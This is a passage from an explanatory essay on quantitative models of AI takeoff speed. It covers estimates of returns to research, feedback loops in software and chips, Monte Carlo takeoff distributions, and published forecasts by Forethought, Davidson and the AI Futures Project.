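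When r is above 1, the formula also implies that software quality becomes infinite on a definite date, because the time approaches 1/(k × g) as the distance grows without limit. This would happen after 2.2 years at an r of 1.2, and after six months at 3.6. Economists call such a result a singularity, and here it means only that the equation no longer describes anything real. In a paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that software could improve by another 6 to 16 OOMs, and they deal with the problem by making the distance to those limits an input. Their other inputs are the initial speed-up, r and the returns to parallel labour, which correspond to g, r and λ here. A distance of 4 OOMs falls short of even the lowest estimate of the limits, though returns could diminish more steeply well before software reaches them.

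### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires a record of research input, a record of what the research achieved, and a way of relating the two. Erdil and colleagues describe four methods. The simplest divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input, which gives a rough figure from very little data. Linear regression works well with enough data. The other two methods treat progress as partly random, which suits a record such as that of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its efficiency mostly rose in small, irregular steps from 2013 to 2024, but jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. The first of these two methods finds the parameters that make the observed record most likely, and is suited to abundant data. The second, Bayesian estimation, is suited to sparse data. It combines the record with a prior judgement about plausible values, and the result may depend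 heavily on that judgement.

| Source | Domain | Method | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Training efficiency in image recognition | Research equation fitted to efficiency records | about 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Running efficiency in computer chess | As above | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Running efficiency in linear programming | As above | 1.1 |
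| Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Running efficiency of automated problem solvers | As above | 3.5 |
| Eth and Davidson, cited by Forethought | AI software | Review of evidence, adjusted for limited compute for experiments | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden, cited by Forethought | AI software | Efficiency estimates, adjusted for gains in capability and limited compute | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, reinforcement learning, language models | Bayesian estimate, with the number of papers as input | central values above 1, wide ranges |
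| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Ratio of growth rates, with OpenAI's staff and compute as input | 0.96 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, compute fixed | The same, with a penalty for fixed compute | 0.32 |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in a 2025 review that automating AI research could lead to a software intelligence explosion. Putting their range of 0.5 to 2 into the equation above would give takeoff times from 36 years to eight months. The width of the range matters less than the fact that it includes values both below and above 1.

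The table's entries are not all independent. Forethought acknowledges that Davidson and Houlden's paper and Eth and Davidson's review both draw heavily on the same Epoch AI estimates, so their similar conclusions do not confirm each other. Three of those estimates are also about the running efficiency of conventional programs, such as chess engines, and their relevance to training large language models is uncertain.

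Ho and Whitfill get 0.96 by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research input. From November 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew at about 1.3 a year in natural logarithms, and its staff at about 0.85. Ho and Whitfill combine the two into a single research input, weighting compute by its share of research spending, which they put at about 0.67. Research input therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year. They take software quality to have grown at 1.1 a year, almost exactly the threefold improvement in the worked case, and 1.1 divided by 1.15 is 0.96.

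The estimate of r therefore depends directly on the disputed rate of past software progress. If software had improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for recent frontier models, its growth rate would be 1.79 and r would be about 1.6. A modeller who raises the software rate should therefore also raise r, and both changes shorten the takeoff.

The figure for research input is no more certain. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities and other companies, but OpenAI's headcount doesn't include the people who produced those ideas. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute probably grow more slowly in academia than in AI companies. If so, including academia would lower the growth of research input and raise r. If input grew at 1.0 a year instead of 1.15, r would be 1.1, above the threshold instead of below it. Counting papers has a similar flaw. A count of papers on language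 leaves out work on computer vision, even though that work contributed a great deal to residual connections, which language models use to pass information past some of a network's layers.

Economists have the same difficulty with older technologies. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated returns to research in several industries in 2020, wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because they could not assemble a record of all the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs. Newer fields pose another problem, because a narrow measure of research input, such as the staff of the leading projects, starts from almost nothing and so grows much faster than a broad one. Erdil and colleagues suggest a minimum test for any measure of input: it should explain the record of progress better than assuming that research input has no effect (λ = 0). They report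 that often no measure passes. Research effort may still be useful in these cases, but the data provide little evidence of how useful it is.

The last row of the table matters most to the argument. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and in a software intelligence explosion compute stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows rapidly. Ho and Whitfill assume that research input is a product of compute and labour, with exponents of about two-thirds and one-third. If only labour grows, r falls to a third of its value, from 0.96 to 0.32, and they note that the same cut would bring all their estimates below 1. Given their figures for spending and staff, r would stay above 1 after the cut only if software had improved more than 30-fold a year. If AI labour is an even worse substitute for compute than this formula assumes, the feedback loop could fail whatever the value of r, a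 possibility that a later section tests.

Davidson and Houlden get a higher number partly because they also adjust r upwards. Their starting estimates measure only efficiency, but AI research also produces systems that can do tasks their predecessors could not, and Forethought thinks that counting this raises r significantly. The dispute is therefore largely about how much more useful each AI researcher becomes as software improves, relative to how much a shortage of compute for experiments holds the researchers back. The historical record is a poor guide to either effect because companies have expanded their staff and compute together, which makes it hard to tell what more labour would have achieved without more compute.

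Ho and Whitfill suggest finding out by experiment. A company could give its researchers compute budgets of randomly chosen sizes and compare what they discover, which would measure the penalty for scarce compute more directly than compute's share of spending does. Others could test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, or measure how much past progress came from better data. Checking a method at the largest scale would take as much compute as training a leading model. Until someone runs these experiments, a central estimate near 1 with a wide range on both sides seems reasonable for r. If compute is strictly fixed, I would put more weight below 1 than Davidson and Houlden's range does.

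### Loops that include chips

Compute will probably not stay fixed, and AI could help expand it. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so each chip does more. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and chip factories. All three increase the AI labour available for the next round of improvement.

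For chip technology, Forethought starts with evidence from Davidson's 2023 report that r has recently been about 5, counting every input to hardware research. If human thought makes up 60% of those inputs, automating it gives an r of about 3. Better chips also let companies train more capable AI, which might double r to 6. Forethought then lowers r to perhaps 4 because the easier discoveries come first, and allows for a further reduction because experts believe current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits. It still considers r "comfortably above 1". Several of these steps are rough guesses, but r starts high enough that they would have to be badly wrong to bring it below 1.

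The argument for chip production relies less on data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which makes r equal to 1. If robots also improve robot technology, r is higher. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

These loops can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. The paper identifies a technological channel between research sectors, as when better chips speed up software research, and an economic channel through output, since a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two channels together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

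A simplified version with two sectors shows how the condition works. Let S be software quality and H hardware efficiency, so that the supply of AI labour is proportional to S × H. AI performs a share f_S of software research and f_H of hardware research, a fixed number of humans do the rest, and λ is 1 in both sectors. If AI labour grows at a rate x, research input grows at f_S × x in software and f_H × x in hardware. Steady growth requires the extra input to offset the increasing difficulty, so software can grow at f_S × x / β_S and hardware at f_H × x / β_H. Together these growth rates have to supply x, the growth in AI labour that produced them. They supply more than x, and growth accelerates, if:

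f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

When λ is 1, r equals 1/β, so each term is a sector's returns to research multiplied by the share of its research that AI performs. With full automation, the condition is that the two values of r sum to more than 1, the same rule Forethought uses to combine loops.

Suppose β is 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware. If AI automates only hardware research, the condition is f_H/0.2 > 1, so growth becomes explosive once AI does more than 20% of that research. If AI automates the same share f of both kinds, the condition is f × (1 + 5) > 1, and the threshold falls to 17%. If AI automates only software research, it would have to do all of it just to reach the threshold.

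The economic channel lowers the threshold further. Suppose that AI also performs the share f of general research, with a β of 3.1, and the same share of the work of producing goods. Suppose too that spending on chips rises in proportion to output, and that machines and buildings earn a third of the economy's income. General research contributes 1/3.1, or 0.32. This rises to 0.48 because a more productive economy also builds more machines, which increase output again. Automating the production of goods contributes another 1. The condition becomes:

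f × (1 + 5 + 0.48 + 1) > 1

The threshold is now 13%. Two-thirds of the sum comes from hardware research, because hardware has by far the lowest β. That low value reflects decades of rapid chip improvement, and the thresholds are much higher if that record is a poor guide to future progress. With a hardware β of 1, the thresholds would be 100% for hardware research alone, 50% for both kinds of research and 29% for the whole economy. These shares also assume that the humans doing the remaining tasks do not become a severe bottleneck.

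In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity within six years when AI performs all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simplified condition may explain why so little automation elsewhere could matter. Fully automating software research contributes exactly 1, the threshold, and automating 5% of everything else adds 0.32. They also find that the result still holds with bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

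The threshold indicates whether growth becomes explosive but not when, because it depends only on the exponents and the shares of automated work, while the date also depends on how fast technology is improving at the start. In the single-loop equation, an r of 1.2 leads to an explosion, but covering the 4 OOMs would take 5.9 years if AI gave no initial speed-up. An r of 0.9 never leads to an explosion, yet with a fivefold initial speed-up, software would cover the same distance in 2.2 years. The explosion may also be far off when r is just above the threshold. With the fivefold speed-up, the singularity would come after 37 years for an r of 1.01, compared with 2.2 years for an r of 1.2. AI performing 13% of the economy's work therefore does not necessarily mean that a takeoff is imminent. The simulation's six years also can't be compared directly with the worked case's 3.5, because the simulation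 ends at a mathematical singularity and the worked case ends at a capability milestone.

Forethought gives rough probabilities that each loop, once AI has fully automated the work in it, would be strong enough for progress to accelerate.

| Loops | Probability that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
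| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start, since a company can begin using better software within days but needs years to build a chip factory. Takeoff could therefore be long even if chip production is very likely to accelerate. The probabilities also leave out regulation and other human decisions that could slow progress, so Forethought's overall estimates would be lower.

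In combining the figures, Forethought assumes that the loops tend to succeed or fail together. If the first two were independent, there would be an 82% chance that at least one was strong enough alone, and adding their values of r could only increase the chance of acceleration. Forethought's 75% is lower because some of the same facts affect both loops. If greater intelligence doesn't help research much, every loop is weaker, and if extra compute does little to make AI more intelligent, both chip loops are weaker. Forethought concludes that this makes the extremes, very fast acceleration or none at all, more plausible than they would be if the loops were independent.

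## Turning uncertain inputs into a distribution of takeoff times

The calculations so far have used one value for each input and produced one takeoff time. But the distance could plausibly be 2 OOMs or 8, and estimates of past software progress differ by large factors. Modellers therefore give each uncertain input a probability distribution and calculate how likely each takeoff time is.

### A case that needs no computer

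With a few convenient assumptions, a modeller can do this by hand. Let m be a speed-up from AI that applies to all progress, so that takeoff time is distance divided by speed and by m. In logarithms:

ln(takeoff time) = ln(distance) − ln(speed) − ln(m)

Now suppose that each input is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the inputs are independent of one another, which the next section questions. Adding or subtracting independent bell curves gives another bell curve, so takeoff time is log-normal too. Its median comes from putting the median of each input into the formula. Its log-spread τ, the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, comes from adding squares:

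τ²(takeoff time) = τ²(distance) + τ²(speed) + τ²(m)

The subtractions become additions because a speed that might be too high or too low adds uncertainty either way.

People usually state their uncertainty as a range, which can be converted to τ. A bell curve has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so for a 90% range, τ = ln(upper end ÷ median) ÷ 1.645. If the distance in the worked case has a 90% range of 2 to 8 OOMs, each end is a factor of 2 from the median of 4, and τ is 0.693 ÷ 1.645, or 0.421. The table also includes a range for speed that extends a factor of 1.6 either side of the median, and a range of 1 to 4 for the speed-up. All three ranges are illustrative.

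| Quantity | Median | 90% range | τ | τ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4 OOMs | 2 to 8 | 0.421 | 0.1776 |
| Speed without AI's help | 1.14 OOMs a year | 0.71 to 1.83 | 0.286 | 0.0816 |
| Speed-up of all progress | 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.421 | 0.1776 |
| Takeoff time | 1.75 years | 0.59 to 5.2 | 0.661 | 0.4368 |

A log-spread of 0.661 puts the ends of the 90% interval a factor of 2.97 above and below the median. In this distribution, takeoff has about a 20% chance of lasting less than a year. Combining the most favourable ends of the three ranges, and then the least favourable, would give a much wider interval of 0.27 to 11.2 years. That interval overstates the uncertainty if the inputs are independent, because a long distance, a low speed and a weak speed-up are then unlikely to occur together.

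The assumption about the research speed-up is slightly wrong. A log-normal speed-up with a 90% range of 1 to 4 has a 5% chance of being below 1, which would mean that AI slows research down. That can happen if people waste time on bad AI output, but it is an odd thing to assume about AI that is close to being able to do the research itself.

### When AI speeds up only software

A more serious mistake is to apply m to everything, because AI that writes better training code does not by itself build more chip factories. If the speed-up applies only to software, the speed in the worked case is 0.519 + 0.146 + 0.477m OOMs a year.

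| Speed-up (m) | Takeoff time if all progress speeds up | Takeoff time if only software speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |

If only software speeds up, takeoff lasts 1.4 times as long when m is 2 and 1.8 times as long when m is 4. The factor grows with m because a larger speed-up leaves chips and hardware further behind.

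With the same ranges as before, the correction moves the median takeoff time from 1.75 years to about 2.4, and the 90% interval from 0.59–5.2 years to about 0.95–6.1. The short end rises by about 60% and the long end by about 17%, because the shortest takeoffs were the ones that relied on a large speed-up. The chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year falls from 20% to about 6%, which matters a great deal to someone planning for a very fast takeoff.

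The corrected distribution is no longer exactly log-normal, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms, but its percentiles are still easy to approximate. No simple formula covers a realistic model, in which research gets harder, spending reaches limits, software may run into a ceiling, and the speed-up grows as AI improves.

### Drawing the inputs at random

Monte Carlo simulation replaces the formula with repetition. The procedure has six steps:

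1. Choose the two milestones, and write down how each growth rate depends on the inputs and on progress so far.
2. Give each uncertain input a probability distribution, and specify which inputs tend to be high or low together.
3. Draw one value for each input at random.
4. Run the model forward from the earlier milestone in small steps of time, updating the growth rates at each step, until it reaches the later milestone or a cut-off date. Record the takeoff time, or record that the draw failed to arrive.
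5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times.
6. Sort the results. The takeoff time that half the draws fall below is the median, and the other percentiles follow in the same way.

One draw in the worked case might have a distance of 5.1 OOMs, growth rates 20% below their central values and a software speed-up of 3. Its speed would be 0.8 × (0.519 + 0.146 + 1.431), or 1.68 OOMs a year, and its takeoff would last 3.0 years.

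Random sampling adds a little error. With 10,000 draws, the estimated median nearly always lies between the true 49th and 51st percentiles, an error of less than two weeks in the hand-worked distribution. The extremes are less precise, because only 100 draws lie beyond the 99th percentile. More draws reduce this error and smooth the curve, but they don't make the inputs, which may be guesses, any more accurate.

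### Choosing the shape of each input

Much of the evidence about takeoff consists of a best guess and a plausible range, so the modeller has to choose how to spread the probability within that range. Common choices are log-normal, log-uniform and triangular distributions. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a distance between 2 and 4 OOMs is as likely as one between 4 and 8. It gives zero probability to values outside its limits. A triangular distribution rises linearly from a minimum to a most likely value, then falls linearly to a maximum.

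| Distribution of distance | Median | Middle 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, with a 90% range of 2 to 8 OOMs | 4.0 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Log-uniform between 2 and 8 | 4.0 | 2.1 to 7.5 |
| Triangular between 2 and 8, with its peak at 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 to 6.9 |

Switching from log-normal to log-uniform barely changes the middle of the results, but it removes every distance above 8 OOMs, which matters to anyone interested in very long takeoffs. The triangular distribution has a higher median because it spreads probability on a linear scale, where 8 is further from 4 than 2 is. Using it would raise the median of the hand-worked takeoff time from 1.75 years to about 2.0, even though the modeller's "best guess" is still 4 OOMs.

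The choice of distribution should depend on the reason for the range. A log-normal distribution suits a distance, since nobody knows a firm upper limit. Hard limits make more sense where they follow from logic, for instance if AI's help can't make m less than 1. A log-uniform distribution suits an input whose order of magnitude is uncertain, when there is no reason to favour the central value. It works badly when the best guess is far from the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Between 1 and 8 OOMs, its median would be 2.8, even if the modeller's best guess were 4. Davidson makes the best guess the median by drawing half his values log-uniformly between the low estimate and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the high estimate. Values outside the range are still impossible under this method.

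### Why the average can mislead

Takeoff time is distance divided by speed, so a small chance of a very low speed can dominate the mean. Suppose the distance is 4 OOMs and the speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.28 OOMs a year. The median takeoff then takes 3.5 years, but one draw in 100 takes more than 175 years, and one in 1,000 takes more than 1,750. The true mean is infinite. A simulation would still produce a finite average, but that average would tend to rise with the number of draws.

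Giving speed a log-normal distribution keeps the mean takeoff time finite. In the hand-worked distribution, the mean is 2.2 years, not far above the median of 1.75. But research feedback can bring the problem back, because software progress becomes very slow when the returns to research, r, are well below 1.

The software-only formula from the previous section shows how sensitive the mean takeoff time is to the range assumed for r. With the same distance of 4 OOMs, fivefold initial speed-up and λ of 0.5, and with r drawn log-uniformly from the published range of 0.4 to 3.6, the median takeoff time is 1.2 years and the mean is about 14 years. The one-eighth of draws with r below about 0.53 account for about four-fifths of that mean. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the median only to 1.5 years, but raises the mean to about 230 years. No one has good enough evidence to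 choose between these two lower limits, so the mean is useless here. Medians and other percentiles are much more stable.

Some draws never reach the later milestone. Software might hit its limits first while compute stays fixed, or the simulation might reach its cut-off date. Dropping these draws makes takeoff look shorter, because it removes the slowest cases. A modeller should report what share of draws never reach the milestone, and can still calculate percentiles for the whole set by treating those draws as longer than all the others. For example, if 30% never reach it, the median is still a finite time, but the 80th percentile is "never".

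Davidson's 2023 percentiles for takeoff time include only draws in which AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. In his separate forecast of that date, the 80th percentile is 2070 and the 90th is 2100 or later, so between 10% and 20% of draws missed the cut-off. If the share was 15% and all of those draws had very long takeoffs, including them would raise the median from 2.9 years to about 3.7, and the 80th percentile from 7.6 years to more than 12.5. The correction is probably smaller, since some takeoffs that finish after 2100 may still be short.

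### Three published distributions

The three models below measure different intervals, and one of them does not report a duration.

| Model | Starts at | Ends at | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could readily automate 100% | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 0.8, 2.9 and 12.5 years |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI that fully automates AI research | No fixed milestone | 57% chance that at least 3 years of progress happen within one year, 18% for at least 10 years |
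| AI Futures Project, December 2025, one forecaster's inputs | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 26% chance of less than 1 year, 43% of less than 3 years |

Davidson's simulation is the oldest and covers the most of the economy. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, determines which tasks AI can perform, and updates software, hardware and spending. Automating half of all research tasks multiplies research output by 2 to 8, depending on how many AI copies are available and how much the remaining human tasks slow research. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can automate 6% of the economy's tasks, after which spending grows faster.

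A single run with the best guess for every input gives a takeoff of about five years, but the median of 10,000 random draws is about three. About one year of the difference comes from a consistency check. Some draws implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development in 2023, which it clearly could not. Davidson redrew most of the inputs in those cases, which lowered the median distance from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about four years. The remaining year comes from allowing for the possibility that research is easier to automate than other work.

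One passage of Davidson's report gives 11 years for the 90th percentile, while the tables give 12.5. The tables also give a median of 4.3 years for takeoff measured only on software and hardware research tasks. Although the simulation is complex, its percentiles are close to those of a log-normal distribution with a log-spread of about 1, compared with 0.66 in the hand-worked case.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson assumed that software for training advanced AI doubled in quality every 2.5 years, a rate about a quarter of that in the worked case. He called this conservative and said a more aggressive assumption would speed up takeoff. The results also depend on how much compute human-level AI would need with 2020 algorithms. Lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP cuts the median takeoff time from 2.9 years to 1.7 and the 90th percentile from 12.5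 to 6.1.

Forethought's model, by Davidson and Houlden, starts roughly where that one stops. At that point, an AI company has replaced each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's compute stays constant. The model samples four inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Log-uniform |
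| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform |
| Returns to parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Uniform |

The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. With inputs at their medians, the first doubling takes 11 days, compared with three months recently, and the second takes about 3% less time than the first. Each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress then slows. At these medians, a run would complete three years' worth of progress in seven or eight months.

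Forethought's result describes the fastest year of each simulation, which need not be the first, so it does not give the time from full automation to any particular capability. It does suggest how quickly software alone might produce a given amount of progress. At the tenfold yearly growth that Forethought assumes, three years of progress is equivalent to 3 OOMs, so its central claim amounts to a 57% chance that software progress equivalent to 3 OOMs fits into a single year. The chance that it fits into four months is 41%.

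### Where the ranges come from

The ranges behind these results are mostly judgements, and a single one can involve several adjustments to the original evidence. Forethought's median r starts from an estimate of 1.4 for training efficiency in computer vision. Forethought doubles this to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, then raises it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments will stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever-larger computers for discovering methods that work only at scale. A final cut to 1.2 allows for the easy discoveries that people will have made before AI takes over the research.

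Each adjustment is reasonable, but several are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. The authors then set the limits at a factor of 3 either side of the result, giving a range from 0.4 to 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of that range lies above 1, which is why Forethought reports a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at the start. This probability summarises the authors' uncertainty about r, and running the simulation adds no evidence for it.

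For the initial speed-up, Forethought draws on an earlier survey in which five AI researchers estimated that AI labour of this kind would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought converts this to a speed-up of 10 for software alone. Other methods give 15, 21 and 28, and a separate forecast for a more capable AI researcher gives 417. Forethought chooses a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will have made some of the easier gains already. Its range of 2 to 32 covers most of these estimates but excludes anything near 417.

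Hard limits can also determine which results the model can produce. Forethought concludes that 30 years of progress will not fit into one year without a major change in how AI works. But the model assumes software is at most 16 years of progress from its limits, so no draw could have produced 30. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on the estimate of that distance, which Forethought identifies as its most uncertain input.

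A variant of the model starts earlier, with AI systems that help researchers only a little, so the median r rises to 1.7 and the distance increases to 14 years of progress. This raises the chance of fitting at least ten years of progress into one from 18% to 32%. The chance of fitting in at least three years hardly changes, at 59%.

### Adjustments after the simulation

Forecasters rarely accept their own model's distribution unadjusted. Davidson thinks his simulation leaves out sudden jumps in capability, which would make some takeoffs very short. He thinks it also leaves out delays in gathering data and putting AI to work, which would make most takeoffs longer. He therefore adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year and lengthens takeoffs generally by about 30%. His personal 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 0.3, 3 and 20 years. The median barely changes,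 but the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th rises from 16 to 67. He does not account for people deliberately slowing down.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model follows an AI developer from the Automated Coder to AI with the research taste of the best human researcher, and then to superintelligence. Research taste means skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Compute keeps growing throughout. With co-author Eli Lifland's inputs, improvements in research taste alone would produce accelerating progress in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. Growing compute can still sustain a takeoff when this feedback is weak, so the model produces fewer extremely fast or slow takeoffs than the group's earlier one.

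The model gives a 43% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder. Lifland's own forecast raises this to 60%, mainly because the model does not include AI that improves chip design, chip production and the wider economy. This moves the median from more than three years to less than three, so a reference to "the AI Futures forecast" is ambiguous unless it specifies the model's or Lifland's.

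The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date is a forecast of when takeoff starts, and an earlier start does not by itself make the takeoff shorter. The group's August 2026 update added to the model the time a developer needs to train a new system before benefiting from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

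Forethought had tried a similar correction and found almost no effect. Its main model already included training time in the initial speed-up, and in the corrected version, developers use some of their software gains to shorten training as progress accelerates. The two groups' views of the bottleneck may therefore be closer than their results are.

In August the AI Futures Project also specified that its forecasts assume development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. Previously, some of its forecasters had assumed this while the documentation implied otherwise. A distribution that includes the chance of a government-imposed pause would have a longer tail, so it would not be directly comparable to these forecasts.

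Brendan Halstead, who joined the August forecast, makes two mechanical adjustments to the simulated takeoffs. To represent AI's effect on chip production, he caps each takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. This halves the chance of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the chance of one longer than ten by three-quarters. To account for delays the model may have missed, he gives each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum length of six months. The numbers are guesses, but other people can see exactly what he changed and try different ones, which is harder when a forecaster adjusts a distribution by eye.

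### When one number replaces the distribution

Policy research often needs a takeoff time as an input, and a single figure is the easiest to borrow. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies whether a regulator could promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and how much regulation delays AI development. He uses an estimate from a takeoff model by the AI Futures Project that going from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 18 months at full speed. He treats this figure as fixed and sets the speed of research in his own model so that takeoff at full speed lasts exactly that long.

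The length of the takeoff matters because safety research takes time. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that put all its compute into safety research would need at least 17.2 months to bring its final model within the risk limit. It has 30 months, 18 for the takeoff and 12 of permitted delay. Keeping both promises therefore becomes impossible if safety research is less than 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes.

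If the rest of the scenario stayed the same, a 12-month takeoff would raise this threshold to 0.72, and a 36-month takeoff would lower it to 0.36. The 12-month case is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, with Lifland's inputs, gave a 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and Gan's endpoint is less demanding than superintelligence.

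Gan accounts for uncertainty about safety productivity by requiring a guarantee to hold for every level that the regulator cannot rule out, and he describes the scenario's numbers as judgements. He also repeats his main results with a 36-month takeoff, refitting the scenario to match, and all but one of his comparisons between policies keep their direction. But this tests only a slower takeoff, and a faster one is the greater threat to his guarantee. A regulator who relied on the guarantee would need a lower bound on takeoff time as well as on productivity, and the 18-month figure is not one. Running the scenario on draws from a full distribution of takeoff times would show how often both promises could be kept.

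## Testing whether the factors are independent

The hand-worked distribution of takeoff times assumed that its inputs are independent, so that learning the true value of one would give no clue about the others. This assumption can fail in three ways. One factor may cause another, as when more chips let researchers run more experiments. Two factors may share a cause, such as a boom in investment. Or the factors may be unrelated while the estimates of them contain the same measurement error. A modeller needs to know which applies, because a shortage of chips would slow software progress if compute drives it, but not if the two estimates merely share an error. In that last case, only the width of the forecast needs correcting.

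### When compute drives software

Suppose physical compute in the worked case grows at half the assumed rate, 0.33 OOMs a year instead of 0.67. If software still improves threefold a year, the total speed falls to 0.81 OOMs a year and takeoff lasts 4.9 years. If software growth halves too, takeoff lasts 7.0 years, twice the original 3.5.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute drives software progress. They use Jones's research equation with experiment compute as the only research input. When that input grows steadily, software growth settles at r times the growth rate of experiment compute. If experiment compute and training compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves software growth. In the worked case, r would be 0.477 ÷ 0.665, or 0.72.

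The paper uses this model to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially. But OpenAI's own spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI reaches a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, it reaches the same milestone seven years later than the trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. The paper describes the scenario as mainly illustrative, and the delays are more useful than the dates, which extrapolate a trend measured only up to 2025.

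The evidence for the causal link is weaker than the forecast might suggest. Steady growth in both compute and time horizons would also occur if investment drove both, or if software improved at a constant pace for reasons unrelated to compute. Whitfill and his co-authors also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and found that time horizons rise with training compute at a similar rate in each. That supports their assumption about how training compute affects capability, but it doesn't test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. The model also assumes that compute is the only research input, which rules out a software intelligence explosion.

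Adding human researchers weakens the link slightly. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would then slow the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. Their calculation appears to give labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute, but swapping the weights changes the estimate by only a few percentage points. In the worked case, if compute has the two-thirds weight and research staff keep growing at OpenAI's recent rate of 0.37 OOMs a year, halving the growth of physical compute would give a takeoff of 6.4 years, much closer to 7.0 than to 4.9. The result also depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which is tested in the next section.

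*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence against such a tight link between compute and algorithmic progress. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Developers could still have produced half of them under a strict cap, such as the compute used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100 chips. However, this count gives small and large improvements equal weight. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations has also doubled each year, so a cap might slow progress more in future.

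A good test of whether compute drives algorithmic progress would change compute and nothing else. The randomly assigned compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill proposed would do this. Without an experiment, a researcher needs an instrument, which is an outside event that affects developers' algorithms only by changing how much compute they have. Export controls on chips are an imperfect candidate, because developers who are short of chips may work harder on efficiency, which would hide some of the slowdown caused by having less compute.

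### When software quality depends on scale

Extra compute can also raise measured software quality without any new research. The formula for effective compute assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated.

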